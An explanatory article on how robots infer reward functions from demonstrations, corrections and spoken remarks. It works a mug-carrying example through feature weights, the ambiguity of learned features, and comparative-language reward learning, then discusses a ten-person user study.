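# Can a verbal explanation tell a robot what its reward features mean?

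## Rewards, features and what a demonstration leaves open

Reward learning is a family of methods in robotics for estimating, from what a person does or says, how that person would score a robot's behaviour. Engineers use it when they cannot write the score down themselves. Chess has a ready-made score of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*), but nobody has such a formula for clearing a table or handing over a drink. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the problem that most of this work still addresses, which is to find the reward function that a person's observed behaviour maximises. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, starting with a known reward and finding good behaviour by trial and error.

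The running example is a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee across a desk, past an open laptop and a person. The laptop's owner has preferences about how the arm should do this, but the robot doesn't know them at first.

### The reward as a weighted sum

A trajectory, written τ, is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the robot: where the arm, the mug and the other objects are at each moment, and how the arm moves next. A reward function R gives each trajectory a number that stands for how much the person likes it. A feature is a measured quantity on which that number depends, such as the mug's distance from the laptop. The usual assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

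R(τ) = θ·Φ(τ) = θ₁Φ₁(τ) + θ₂Φ₂(τ) + …

Here Φ₁(τ) is the value of feature 1 summed over the whole trajectory, and the weight θ₁ sets how much that feature counts and in which direction. If feature 1 is the mug's distance from the laptop, a positive θ₁ means the owner wants the mug kept away, a negative θ₁ means the owner wants it near, and zero means the owner does not care.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the reward in this form, with features known in advance, and a lot of later work still uses it. It can express many preferences. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, simulated users of a mug-carrying arm by giving each of five features a weight of +1, −1 or 0. Excluding the case where every weight is 0, this gives 242 different preferences.

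The form also works on real data when the features suit the task. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) fitted weights to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. Their 22 features were the miles driven on each class of road and the number of each kind of turn. On trips held back for testing, the most likely route under the fitted weights shared 79 per cent of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72 per cent for a model that picked the fastest route.

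### From behaviour to beliefs about the weights

People demonstrate imperfectly. Someone guiding a heavy arm by hand will wobble, or cut a corner. Researchers therefore model the demonstrator as noisily rational: better trajectories are more probable, and worse ones remain possible. In symbols,

P(τ | θ) ∝ exp(R(τ)),

where the constant of proportionality makes the probabilities of all available trajectories add up to one. Two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times likelier. Ziebart and colleagues derived the formula from the principle of maximum entropy. Many probability distributions over routes have the same average features as the demonstrations, and theirs is the one that builds in no further preference among routes.

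Many versions multiply the reward by a number β that represents how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best option. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that setting β too high is particularly harmful, since the robot then treats the person's mistakes as intentional.

Bayes' rule turns the model round, from the probability of behaviour given weights to the probability of weights given behaviour:

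P(θ | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | θ) × P(θ).

P(θ) is the prior, the robot's belief about θ before it has seen anything. To update the odds of one hypothesis about θ against another, the robot multiplies them by how many times likelier the observed behaviour is under the first than under the second.

Demonstrations are only one source of such evidence. In a physical correction, the person pushes or steers the arm while it moves. Older controllers returned to the planned path once the person let go, whereas *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) treats the push as evidence about θ. In a preference comparison, the person picks the better of two trajectories. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* that this choice carries at most one bit of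 information. The person can also speak, either to give an instruction ("keep the cup away from my laptop") or to say how the last run should have differed ("move farther from the stove").

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses the same formula for all of these kinds of feedback by treating each as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the options are the two that the robot shows the person. In a demonstration, they are all the trajectories the person could have performed, and in an utterance, everything the person could have said. The robot needs a rule that maps each option to trajectories, because only trajectories have rewards. This rule is trivial for demonstrations, where each option is already a trajectory, but finding one for sentences is most of the difficulty.

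If each kind of feedback has a likelihood and is independent of the others given θ, the robot can combine them by multiplying their likelihoods. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) writes out this rule for demonstrations, corrections and preferences, and *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does so for a push and the words that come with it.

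### Two routes past the laptop

Suppose the laptop is on the left of the desk and the person is on the right. Route A swings right, carrying the mug far from the laptop and close to the person. Route B swings left, over the laptop and away from the person. Each feature has a value of 1 or 0 for the whole route, so distance from the laptop and closeness to the person are (1, 1) for route A and (0, 0) for route B. The owner guides the arm by hand along route A.

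Perhaps the owner is worried about the laptop, so that θ = (1, 0). Or perhaps the owner just wants the coffee within reach, so that θ = (0, 1). On either hypothesis A has a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, and with these two routes as the only options

P(A) = e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 2.72 / 3.72 ≈ 0.73.

The demonstration is equally likely under both hypotheses, so a robot that began at even odds stays there. More demonstrations of A leave the odds unchanged, however many there are. A more careful demonstrator doesn't help either, because β = 3 raises the probability to 0.95 under both hypotheses.

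The demonstrations give the robot evidence about the sum θ₁ + θ₂, because the chance of choosing A depends on it. Ten choices of A in a row favour an owner who wants both things, θ = (1, 1), by about six to one over an owner who wants only one of them. But the robot cannot tell how the sum divides between the two features. For example, θ = (2, −1) fits as well as (1, 0), even though it describes an owner who would rather not have the mug nearby.

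The tie does no harm while the desk stays as it is, because all these owners prefer A. Suppose the laptop now stands next to the person. Route C keeps clear of both, with features (1, 0), and route D passes close to both, with features (0, 1).

| Weights θ | What the owner wants | Chance of A over B | Chance of C over D |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | mug far from the laptop | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| (0, 1) | mug close to the person | 0.73 | 0.27 |
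| (1, 1) | both | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| (2, −1) | mug far from the laptop and from the person | 0.73 | 0.95 |

If, after watching the owner a hundred times, the robot still assigns equal probability to (1, 0) and (0, 1), then C and D have the same expected reward and it has no grounds for choosing between them.

The owner could settle the matter by demonstrating again at the rearranged desk. An owner who fears for the laptop, with θ = (1, 0), is 2.7 times as likely to choose C there as an owner with θ = (0, 1), and two such choices bring the odds to about 7 to 1. The owner could also have said "Keep the cup away from my laptop" at the start. Suppose that an owner with θ = (1, 0) would say this 45 times in 100, and an owner with θ = (0, 1) only 5 times. The sentence is then nine times as likely under the laptop hypothesis, and hearing it moves the odds from 50:50 to 90:10. This is slightly stronger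 evidence than the two demonstrations provide, and it doesn't require rearranging the desk.

The factor of nine is made up for the example. A real system has to get this factor from a model of how people choose their words. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) proposes a speaker who aims both to get the right action now and to describe the underlying preference for later use. The balance between these aims matters a great deal here, because "Go round to the right" gets the arm onto route A just as surely as the sentence about the laptop does, but both sorts of owner are equally likely to say it, so it doesn't change the odds.

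### The tie is the normal case

The example's numbers are simplified, but the ambiguity is general. Ng and Russell described a large set of reward functions for which the same observed behaviour is optimal, and a current textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), calls the problem inherently ill-posed. Some of these reward functions are absurd. Ziebart and colleagues observe that if every weight is zero, all trajectories are equally good, so whatever the person did was optimal.

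This hardly matters for plain imitation. Abbeel and Ng showed that a robot whose expected feature totals equal the demonstrator's does as well as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are. Problems arise when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust show how to construct infinite families of rewards that produce the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour once actions there have different consequences. They also cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that observing the same agent in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant.

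That amounts to moving the laptop, which is sound advice when data are plentiful. Rawat and Rust describe an application to Google Maps that learned from 110 million trips. But the owner of one coffee mug will give only a handful of demonstrations, most at the same desk. The strongest argument for using language is that a sentence can distinguish between hypotheses when the available demonstrations cannot.

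### Where features come from

All of this assumes a list of features. Traditionally an engineer writes the list, with one formula per feature. The robot then learns quickly because it has only a few weights to find, but the approach fails when the person cares about something that is not on the list. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) argues that for most real tasks no designer can name every relevant feature in advance, and that defining even a known feature can take long trial and error. Mehta and Losey give the example of a robot arm brought to a factory to attach chair legs. Its makers are unlikely to have supplied a feature for the angle of a chair leg.

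A gap in the list does more harm than leaving one wish unmet. Bajcsy and colleagues update the weights after a push by a simple rule,

new θ = old θ + α(Φ(corrected trajectory) − Φ(planned trajectory)),

where α sets the size of the step. Say the owner pushes the arm from route B to route A because there is a notebook under route B, and the list has no feature for notebooks. The features change by (1, 1), so the rule raises the weights for laptop distance and for closeness to the person, and the robot carries two preferences the owner never expressed into every later task.

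The obvious alternative is to learn the features from data, by training a neural network on the raw state. In the mug task of Hwang and colleagues, that state is 19 numbers giving the positions and rotations of the gripper, the objects and the human. Nothing is missing from the list any more, but the robot has far more hypotheses to tell apart. Bobu and colleagues note that a single demonstration of keeping the cup away from the laptop would also fit a person who wants the cup upright or who likes curved paths. A newer option is to have a language model, a network trained on text, write the code for a feature. The system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) does this when a user complains about something the existing features do not cover.

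A learned feature has only an index, unlike one coded on request, which has a name from the start. The factor of nine for the spoken instruction therefore applies only if the robot knows that "laptop" means Φ₁. If it is 80 per cent sure of that and gives the other 20 per cent to Φ₂, the same sentence moves the odds to 74:26 instead of 90:10. If it has no idea which feature the word refers to, the odds stay at 50:50, however clearly the owner speaks.

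Researchers have taken five approaches to tying a person's words to quantities in a robot's reward that nobody has named. Yang and colleagues train the robot to match words to learned features, using pairs of trajectories with sentences that describe how the two differ. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, look for the names after training, by searching the robot's network for internal units that correspond to concepts such as "slow". *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing* represents the view that features should be written in words from the start. Bobu and colleagues would have people show a feature instead of describing it, by guiding the robot's arm from states where the feature is strong to states where it is weak. Hwang and colleagues and Abi Nader and colleagues use words to pick out which features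 matter, and set the weights mostly from the person's behaviour.

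## Why a learned feature comes without a name

In the example of routes A and B, the robot could not determine which of two things the owner wanted, but more varied evidence would have settled it. Learned features add an ambiguity that no amount of evidence about the owner's preferences can remove. Suppose the robot has seen enough choices, across enough desk arrangements, to predict the owner's score for any trajectory exactly. It may still have no feature that corresponds to "distance from the laptop", and if it has one, it cannot determine which feature it is.

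### The same reward in different coordinates

Take two features, the mug's distance from the laptop and its height above the desk, and an owner with weights θ = (2, −1). This owner wants the mug far from the laptop and, less strongly, low over the desk. A network could equally well have learned two mixtures of these quantities. In general, let A be any invertible matrix (one whose effect another matrix can undo) and replace the features Φ with AΦ. If the weights change from θ to A⁻ᵀθ, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse, then

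(A⁻ᵀθ) · (AΦ) = θᵀA⁻¹AΦ = θ · Φ.

A cancels out, and every trajectory keeps the reward it had. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees, for instance, gives the features

Ψ₁ = 0.71 × (distance + height)

Ψ₂ = 0.71 × (height − distance)

and the weights (0.71, −2.12). A trajectory with distance 3 and height 1 had a reward of 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. Its new features are 2.83 and −1.41, and the new weights turn these into 5 again.

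In the noisily rational model, only rewards affect what the owner is likely to do, so both descriptions fit the owner's behaviour equally well, however much of it the robot sees. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) proves a related result for a reward that is the sum of several objectives. A rich enough set of comparisons determines the total reward for every trajectory. But with two objectives the data don't determine which is which, and with three or more, infinitely many rotations and reflections can remain possible.

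A preference for simple weights doesn't break the tie in favor of the original features. A penalty on the sum of squared weights can't separate the two descriptions, because that sum is 5 both before and after the rotation. A penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is often used to keep the number of active features small, does separate them, but here it favors the mixtures (2.83 against 3). That penalty is lowest for a rotation in which one feature carries the entire reward, and nobody could learn anything about laptops from that feature.

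The mixtures don't affect planning, since the robot finds the same best trajectory either way, but they can make it misapply a correction. Suppose the owner says "Stay farther from the laptop", and this means adding 1 to the weight on distance, which takes θ from (2, −1) to (3, −1). In the rotated coordinates, the same request changes both weights, by (0.71, −0.71). If the robot treated Ψ₁ as laptop distance and added 1 to its weight alone, the weights in the original coordinates would become (2.71, −0.29). The robot would keep farther from the laptop, but it would also lose most of the weight that keeps the mug low. If the owner repeated the request, the weights would become (3.41, 0.41), and the robot would start lifting the mug.

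### Features learned without any reward

A robot can also learn features from recordings of the world, without using preferences. Researchers hope that a network trained to compress camera images will learn the separate factors that vary in the scene, one per coordinate. They call such a representation disentangled, and they call the training unsupervised because nobody labels the data.

The same difficulty arises if distance and height vary independently across the recordings, each along a bell curve of the same width. Ψ₁ and Ψ₂ then also vary independently along bell curves of that width, so the recordings can't show which pair is the real one. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that for any two or more independent factors, not just those that follow bell curves, infinitely many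 one-to-one remappings mix every factor into every coordinate and leave the distribution of the data unchanged. A method that uses only the data cannot distinguish the original factors from the remapped ones, so if it separates one set perfectly, it mixes the other.

They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method. They found no way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors.

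The theorem covers arbitrary data, but Locatello and colleagues note that real scenes may have structure that a method can exploit if its designers build in the right assumptions. Later results are more encouraging. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) showed in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that, for a large family of networks, training determines the representation up to a linear transformation, the freedom that the matrix A describes. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extended this kind of result to a network's inner layers. They removed much of the remaining freedom with independent component analysis, which rotates the axes until the coordinates are as statistically independent as possible. On microscope images of cells, the method separated biological differences from differences between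 laboratory batches.

That still leaves the order and signs of the coordinates open. Nelson and colleagues see no reasonable way to settle these from data, since nothing determines whether a position should count from left to right or from right to left. Five names and directions can be attached to five features in 5! × 2⁵ = 3,840 ways. This is far better than infinitely many, and the owner could identify the right one by answering twelve well-chosen yes-or-no questions.

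But the calculation assumes that the independent components are the things people have words for. On a real desk the laptop usually stands in front of its owner, so distance from the laptop and distance from the person rise and fall together, and a method based on independence has no basis for separating them. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, question whether the true factors are even the right target. An apple looks ripe because of biological processes that most people know nothing about, and a robot could recover those causes perfectly yet still lack the concept of "redness", which people use every day.

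### How a feature set can miss a concept

The simplest failure is that the robot lacks the concept. Bobu's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, describes an assistive robot that moved a cup within inches of its user's face because it lacked the concept of personal space. Such gaps can be hard to detect. Bobu and Peng (2022), in a paper also called *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, point out that an expressive set of features can often explain a person's input even when the person had something else in mind. The robot then attributes any poor fit to human error. Each input alone fits some hypothesis about the feature weights, so only a broad range of inputs reveals that no hypothesis fits them all.

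A concept can also be spread over several coordinates. A network might represent the mug's position relative to the laptop as a left-right distance and a front-back distance. Both are relevant, but the robot has to change two weights together in response to "farther". Or one coordinate may mix the concept with something else, as Ψ₁ mixes distance with height, so that raising the mug counts as moving it away.

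Labelled training data do not reliably prevent mixing. Marconato and colleagues describe a network that learns from labelled images to report the shape and size of a figure. Its outputs should not help predict which corner of the image the figure is closer to, yet in such cases a second network can often use them to predict the corner better than chance. The researchers call this concept leakage.

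Finally, the feature may be too narrow or too broad. It may measure distance from laptops when the owner means electronics, and the error won't show until the robot encounters another device, such as a phone. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* uses this example, and its edits add missing features, remove irrelevant ones and broaden narrow ones. Even a feature of the right breadth may not determine how near is too near, because, as Bobu observes, the meaning of "close" varies between people and contexts.

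### A measure of agreement

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, give a formula for how well a robot's features match a person's. They propose four criteria. The features should capture everything relevant to the task and nothing irrelevant, the person's features should be easy to recover from them with little human effort, and people should be able to understand them. Write H(s) for the values of the person's own features in a situation s and Φ(s) for the robot's. In slightly simplified notation, the score is

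alignment = −min over F of Σ ‖FᵀΦ(s) − H(s)‖² − λ × (number of robot features).

F is a matrix that translates the robot's features into the person's. The first term finds the best translation and adds up its squared errors over all situations, so it penalises missing concepts. The second term penalises surplus features, and λ sets how heavily. The requirement that F be linear represents ease of recovery, because a simple translation can be learned from fewer examples. The formula has no term for understanding, which Bobu and colleagues argue takes little extra work once the robot has F, since it can then show the person situations labelled with its translated values.

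The scores below are for an owner who cares about laptop distance and height. E is the part of height that cannot be predicted from distance.

| Robot's features | Translation error | Number of features | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| distance, height | 0 | 2 | −2λ |
| Ψ₁, Ψ₂ (the mixtures) | 0 | 2 | −2λ |
| distance, height, room brightness | 0 | 3 | −3λ |
| distance only | E | 1 | −E − λ |

If λ is larger than E, the set without height scores better than the complete one, so the designer has to keep λ small enough that the benefit of having one fewer feature never outweighs the loss of a concept. The sum also has to cover varied situations, because on desks where the laptop is the only electronic device, a laptop feature translates perfectly into an electronics feature.

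The mixtures tie for first place because F can rotate them back. Marconato and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a person and a machine can communicate when the person can transfer a concept's name to one of the machine's coordinates. They picture the person turning one knob per concept and watching the coordinates respond. The names transfer if each coordinate responds to only one knob and only rises or only falls as that knob is turned in one direction. Ψ₁ fails this test because it responds to both distance and height. A coordinate that rose as the mug moved away from the laptop and then fell again would also fail, because "farther" would have no fixed sign.

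The right standard depends on how the robot uses the words. If it learns a direction in feature space for each phrase, the looser standard is enough, and "farther from the laptop" can mean (0.71, −0.71). But some systems interpret an instruction with a relevance mask, a list of ones and zeros that keeps some features and drops the others. No mask can isolate laptop distance from the mixtures. With the weights (0.71, −2.12), dropping Ψ₂ leaves a reward of 0.5 × distance + 0.5 × height, so the robot raises the mug. Dropping Ψ₁ leaves 1.5 × distance − 1.5 × height, which gives keeping the mug low as much weight as keeping it away from the laptop.

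The formula is hard to apply because H exists only in the person's head. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no practical way to maximise the score, and they found few studies that measure anything like it. One of these compared features trained with human supervision, features trained without it, and raw observations. The supervised features were better aligned in most cases. The unsupervised features were better than raw observations if they separated the factors well enough and significantly worse if they did not, as the proof by Locatello and colleagues would lead us to expect.

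### Is this the symbol grounding problem?

The question of how words connect to the world is older than robot reward learning. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a computer program could have meanings of their own, rather than only the meanings people give them when they read them. He compared the program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unknown symbols. He proposed connecting elementary symbols to detectors that pick out categories from sensory input, which a neural network could learn from examples paired with names. Other words could then be defined using these symbols. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can recognise a zebra from the description "horse with stripes".

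Unlike those dictionary entries, a robot's learned features are connected to the world. The network computes Ψ₁ from sensor readings, and its value changes when the mug moves. Harnad distinguishes discriminating (telling two inputs apart) from identifying (naming an input), and notes that one can do the former without the latter. The robot can already tell a near pass from a far one, and the owner knows what "laptop" means. But they have no agreement about which word goes with which quantity, and more or better sensors won't supply one.

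The dictionary problem returns if a language model interprets the request. The model can relate "laptop" to "electronics" and to "spill", but none of these relations connects the word to coordinate 1 of another network. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) discusses a suggestion by Søgaard that the vector spaces of language models may have the same structure as our representations of the world. If so, one might match words to features by the shape of the two spaces alone. This could work where the shape is irregular enough to fit in only one way, but the bell curve in the example looks the same from every angle, so its shape cannot determine the match.

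Philosophers still dispute whether sensors are enough for meaning, and *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that Harnad's solution fails. The mug's owner doesn't need to settle that question, as long as the robot responds to "farther from the laptop" by moving the mug away from the laptop without changing its height.

### What could fix the axes

Rewards and recordings don't link words to changes in the features, so a person or a program has to provide that link. A feature written under its name from the start never involves the matrix A, but its formula still has to measure what the owner means. An owner who teaches a feature by guiding the arm has to keep the height constant, or the robot may learn another mixture. For a network that is already trained, Marconato and colleagues say the usual procedure is to feed it inputs annotated with human concepts and look for coordinates that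 match those concepts.

The owner can also comment on pairs of trajectories. If the second trajectory keeps the mug one unit farther from the laptop at the same height, the features Ψ change by (0.71, −0.71). When the owner says "that one stayed farther from the laptop", the robot can link those words to that direction in feature space. Most pairs also differ in height and speed, so one remark leaves the direction uncertain, and the robot needs enough remarks for the unrelated differences to average out.

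## The view that words can be matched to learned features by training

Yang and colleagues treat each phrase as a direction in the robot's feature space, which need not line up with any axis. They train one network to turn a trajectory into a list of numbers (its embedding) and another to turn a sentence into a list of the same length. Training adjusts both networks to share one space, in which "move faster" points from slow trajectories towards fast ones.

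This avoids the problem of mixed coordinates. If training rotates the trajectory embeddings, it can rotate the sentence embeddings with them, so every phrase still points in the right direction and no coordinate needs a name. The owner also doesn't need to use the exact words of the training data, because a network already trained on a lot of text treats "quicker" much like "faster".

The best argument for the approach is that it separates learning what words mean from learning what a user wants. The training sentences only describe how two trajectories differ, so "move faster" is the right label for a pair whose second trajectory is faster, even if every user wants the robot to go slowly. A manufacturer could therefore collect descriptions once, from anybody, and each new owner would only have to express preferences.

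Researchers had put language and motion into one space before. *Deep Multimodal Embedding* (2015) mapped instructions, together with 3D scans of the scene, into the same space as movements of a robot's gripper. *Contrastive Language, Action, and State Pre-training for Robot Learning* (2023) represented each sentence and each behaviour as a bell curve instead of a point, because one sentence can describe many behaviours and one behaviour can fit many sentences. Both papers match a sentence to a whole behaviour, while Yang's group matches it to the difference between two behaviours. This suits corrections better, since "farther" only has meaning relative to what the robot has just done.

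### Training on differences

Each training example is a triple: trajectory A, trajectory B and a sentence that describes how B differs from A. Write φA and φB for the trajectory embeddings and ψ for the sentence embedding (a small ψ, unrelated to the mixtures Ψ₁ and Ψ₂). Training minimises

loss = −log sigmoid(ψ · (φB − φA)),

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The dot product is large when the sentence points the same way as the change from A to B, and the loss is then small.

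Suppose φA = (0.2, 0.5), φB = (0.7, 0.5), and "move farther from the laptop" has the embedding ψ = (1, 0). The change from A to B is (0.5, 0), its dot product with ψ is 0.5, the sigmoid is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. Swapping the trajectories changes the dot product to −0.5 and raises the loss to 0.97. If the two trajectories differed only in the second coordinate, the loss would be 0.69 in either order.

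Each training step moves ψ slightly towards the change it describes and adjusts the trajectory embeddings to fit ψ. Over many pairs, this averages out the unrelated differences. Suppose the second coordinate is height, and two pairs are labelled "farther from the laptop". One differs by (0.5, 0.3) because B is also higher, and the other by (0.5, −0.3) because B is lower. The first pair pulls ψ up in the height coordinate and the second pulls it down by the same amount, which leaves only the change in distance.

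The loss would also fall if training made the vectors longer. Doubling ψ in the example cuts the loss from 0.47 to 0.31, although the words fit the change no better. A second term therefore penalises trajectory embeddings longer than 1 and sentence embeddings whose length differs from 1.

Yang and colleagues start with T5, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, as their sentence encoder, because training one from scratch would take far too many triples. They first train the trajectory encoder with T5 held fixed, then train both.

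They tested this on two simulated arms, one picking up a cube beside a bottle and the other pressing a button. On new trajectories and sentences, the sentence's embedding pointed in the right direction in 84.9 per cent of triples for the cube and 82.9 per cent for the button, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When they left T5 fixed throughout, the figures were 76.3 and 73.4 per cent. One likely reason for the gap is that "faster" and "slower" occur in much the same sentences, so a model trained on text places them close together, whereas this task requires them to point in opposite directions.

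An earlier version of the work also trained the encoder by having another network rebuild each trajectory from its embedding. Tien, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Robot Behavior via Comparative Language Feedback*, note that this makes the embedding retain information but does not align it with the features behind a person's reward. They used the sentences to align it, which fits the proof by Locatello and colleagues that recordings alone cannot separate the factors. The size of the language model mattered little, as the smallest of three versions of BERT, another text model, did nearly as well as the largest. All three scored between 0.861 and 0.871 on validation data.

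### From a remark to a reward

The simplest use of the shared space is to improve one trajectory. The robot performs it, the person comments, and the robot searches a stored set for the trajectory whose difference from the last one best matches the comment. With simulated users, trajectories improved over 15 rounds but stayed below the best available. Each round uses only the latest comment, so the robot can cycle among good trajectories without reaching the best one.

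Learning a reward function avoids this, because every remark stays in the data. If the robot shows a trajectory φ and the person's remark is ψ, the robot takes φ + ψ as an improved trajectory and assumes that the person prefers it:

P(improved over shown) = exp r(φ + ψ) / (exp r(φ + ψ) + exp r(φ)).

Here r is the reward function the robot is learning. The improved trajectory is imaginary, and perhaps no robot arm could perform it, but r can still score the point φ + ψ. This is the explicit part of the evidence.

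The robot also infers implicit preferences from what the person did not say. Someone who says "farther from the laptop" could have said "lower", so they presumably valued extra distance more. The robot draws other sentences ψ′ from a stored list and assumes that the person also prefers φ + ψ to each φ + ψ′.

For example, suppose the coordinates are laptop distance and height, the reward is the weighted sum θ · φ, and the owner has either θ = (2, −1) or θ = (2, −3). Both possible owners care equally about distance from the laptop, but the second cares more about keeping the mug low. The robot hears "farther from the laptop", ψ = (1, 0). The explicit probability is sigmoid(2) = 0.88 for both owners, so it doesn't distinguish them. The unspoken alternative "lower", ψ′ = (0, −1), is worth 1 to the first owner and 3 to the second. The probability of preferring more distance to less height is therefore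 sigmoid(2 − 1) = 0.73 for the first and sigmoid(2 − 3) = 0.27 for the second, which makes the choice of remark 2.7 times as likely to come from the first owner's weights as from the second's.

In simulation, the two parts together worked better than either alone, and the robot's predictions of the user's choices improved faster than with preference comparisons. But the implicit inference can go wrong. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a remark counts the same whatever trajectory the user was shown, so the inference ignores that trajectory. Suppose the mug is already as far from the laptop as the desk allows and slightly too high. Either owner will say "lower", and the robot will conclude that height matters more than the laptop. Yang and colleagues use a neural network for r, which can represent that extra distance adds little reward beyond some point, but it has to learn this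 from the same remarks. Their simulated users were more likely to mention a feature the higher its weight and the further the trajectory fell short on it, but real people may choose their remarks differently.

Training teaches ψ to measure a change in a feature, but the robot also adds ψ to φ to produce that change, and the training loss doesn't guarantee that this works. Suppose the first coordinate of φ is the mug's distance from the laptop and the second is that distance plus the mug's height. The vector (1, 0) measures distance perfectly. But adding it to φ raises the distance by 1 and leaves distance plus height unchanged, so the imagined mug is also one unit lower. The robot then records a preference for less height when the owner asked only for more distance. The two uses of ψ agree when different concepts lie at right angles, but no term in the loss enforces this. The accuracy figures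 of 84.9 and 82.9 per cent cover only how well ψ measures changes. The robot did learn useful rewards in simulation, so the distortion was evidently not ruinous there.

### Ten people, a spoon and a pan

In the test with people, a small robot arm in front of a kitchen set had to take a spoon off a hook above a stove without passing over a pan. Yang and colleagues trained the shared space on trajectories from this scene and then asked ten participants to teach the robot in two ways, by typing remarks about single trajectories and by choosing between two trajectories. Each participant answered 20 queries with each method, and half began with remarks. After every five queries, they rated the trajectory ranked highest by the reward learned so far, on a scale from 1 to 5.

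Average scores in the closing survey were 23.9 per cent higher for remarks. Each query also took 11.3 per cent less time, typing included, because participants had one trajectory to watch instead of two and did not have to agonise over near-equal pairs. They were less impressed by the convenience of typing:

| Participants satisfied with the method's | Remarks | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| time efficiency | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
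| adaptability | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| convenience | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, an overview of the group's research, reports a much larger advantage, with language almost twice as fast as comparisons in wall-clock time. The two figures are compatible only if language also needs fewer queries. If each query takes 11.3 per cent less time, doubling the speed would require about 56 per cent as many queries.

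Over the whole session, participants rated the learned behaviour significantly higher with remarks. But the average rating with remarks fell between the fifth query and the tenth, though further learning would be expected to raise it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the rating after five queries may have been too high by chance, because there were only ten participants and their scores varied widely, or that participants were more lenient when they had watched only five trajectories. Under either explanation, the early rating overstates how well the method worked, and it is included in the significant result.

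The instructions raise a larger doubt, because they gave participants three examples of suitable remarks: "move faster", "avoid the pan better" and "be more adept at picking up the spoon". The researchers had generated the training sentences from only three features, which were speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon. They also told participants to aim for getting the spoon and avoiding the pan, which left mainly the speed to personal taste. Participants rated their own machine-learning experience at 4.1 out of 5 on average, according to the journal extension of the work, *Active reward learning and iterative trajectory improvement from comparative language feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

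So the study is decent evidence that people can teach a robot efficiently in words close to those it was trained on, but weak evidence about other wording. The time saved also doesn't account for the work of preparing the shared space, for which the researchers collected 321 trajectories and 496 sentences. A manufacturer could do that work once for many owners, but only if they all have similar kitchens. And because the study compared language with preference comparison, it doesn't show whether language teaches better than demonstration.

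### Choosing what to show next

In that study the robot showed trajectories at random. Hirota and colleagues have it pick the one whose remark should teach it most. For each candidate trajectory they compute

expected information = H(remark) − average of H(remark | θ).

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights θ, averaged over the weights it considers possible. A trajectory is good if the robot can't predict the person's remark but the person could easily choose it.

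In the first example, one owner is worried about the laptop and the other wants the coffee within reach. Suppose the robot considers them equally likely. If it takes a route over the laptop and away from the person, the first owner would say "farther from the laptop" and the second "closer to me". The robot has one bit of uncertainty about the remark and each owner has zero, so the answer tells the robot which owner it has. If the arm moves so fast that both owners would say "slower", the robot can predict the remark and learns nothing about which owner it has. It also learns nothing if both owners would choose between the same two remarks at random, because its uncertainty about the remark then equals each owner's.

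The calculation needs a model of what people say. Hirota and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum and that the weights and embeddings have a length of about 1. The dot product of two vectors of length 1 is largest when they are equal, so the embedding of the ideal trajectory equals the weight vector θ. In this model, a remark is more probable the more closely its direction matches the direction from the trajectory shown to the ideal one. A person is therefore unlikely to say "farther" if the mug is already far from the laptop. Hirota and colleagues use this model only to choose queries, and they still fit a neural network to the answers.

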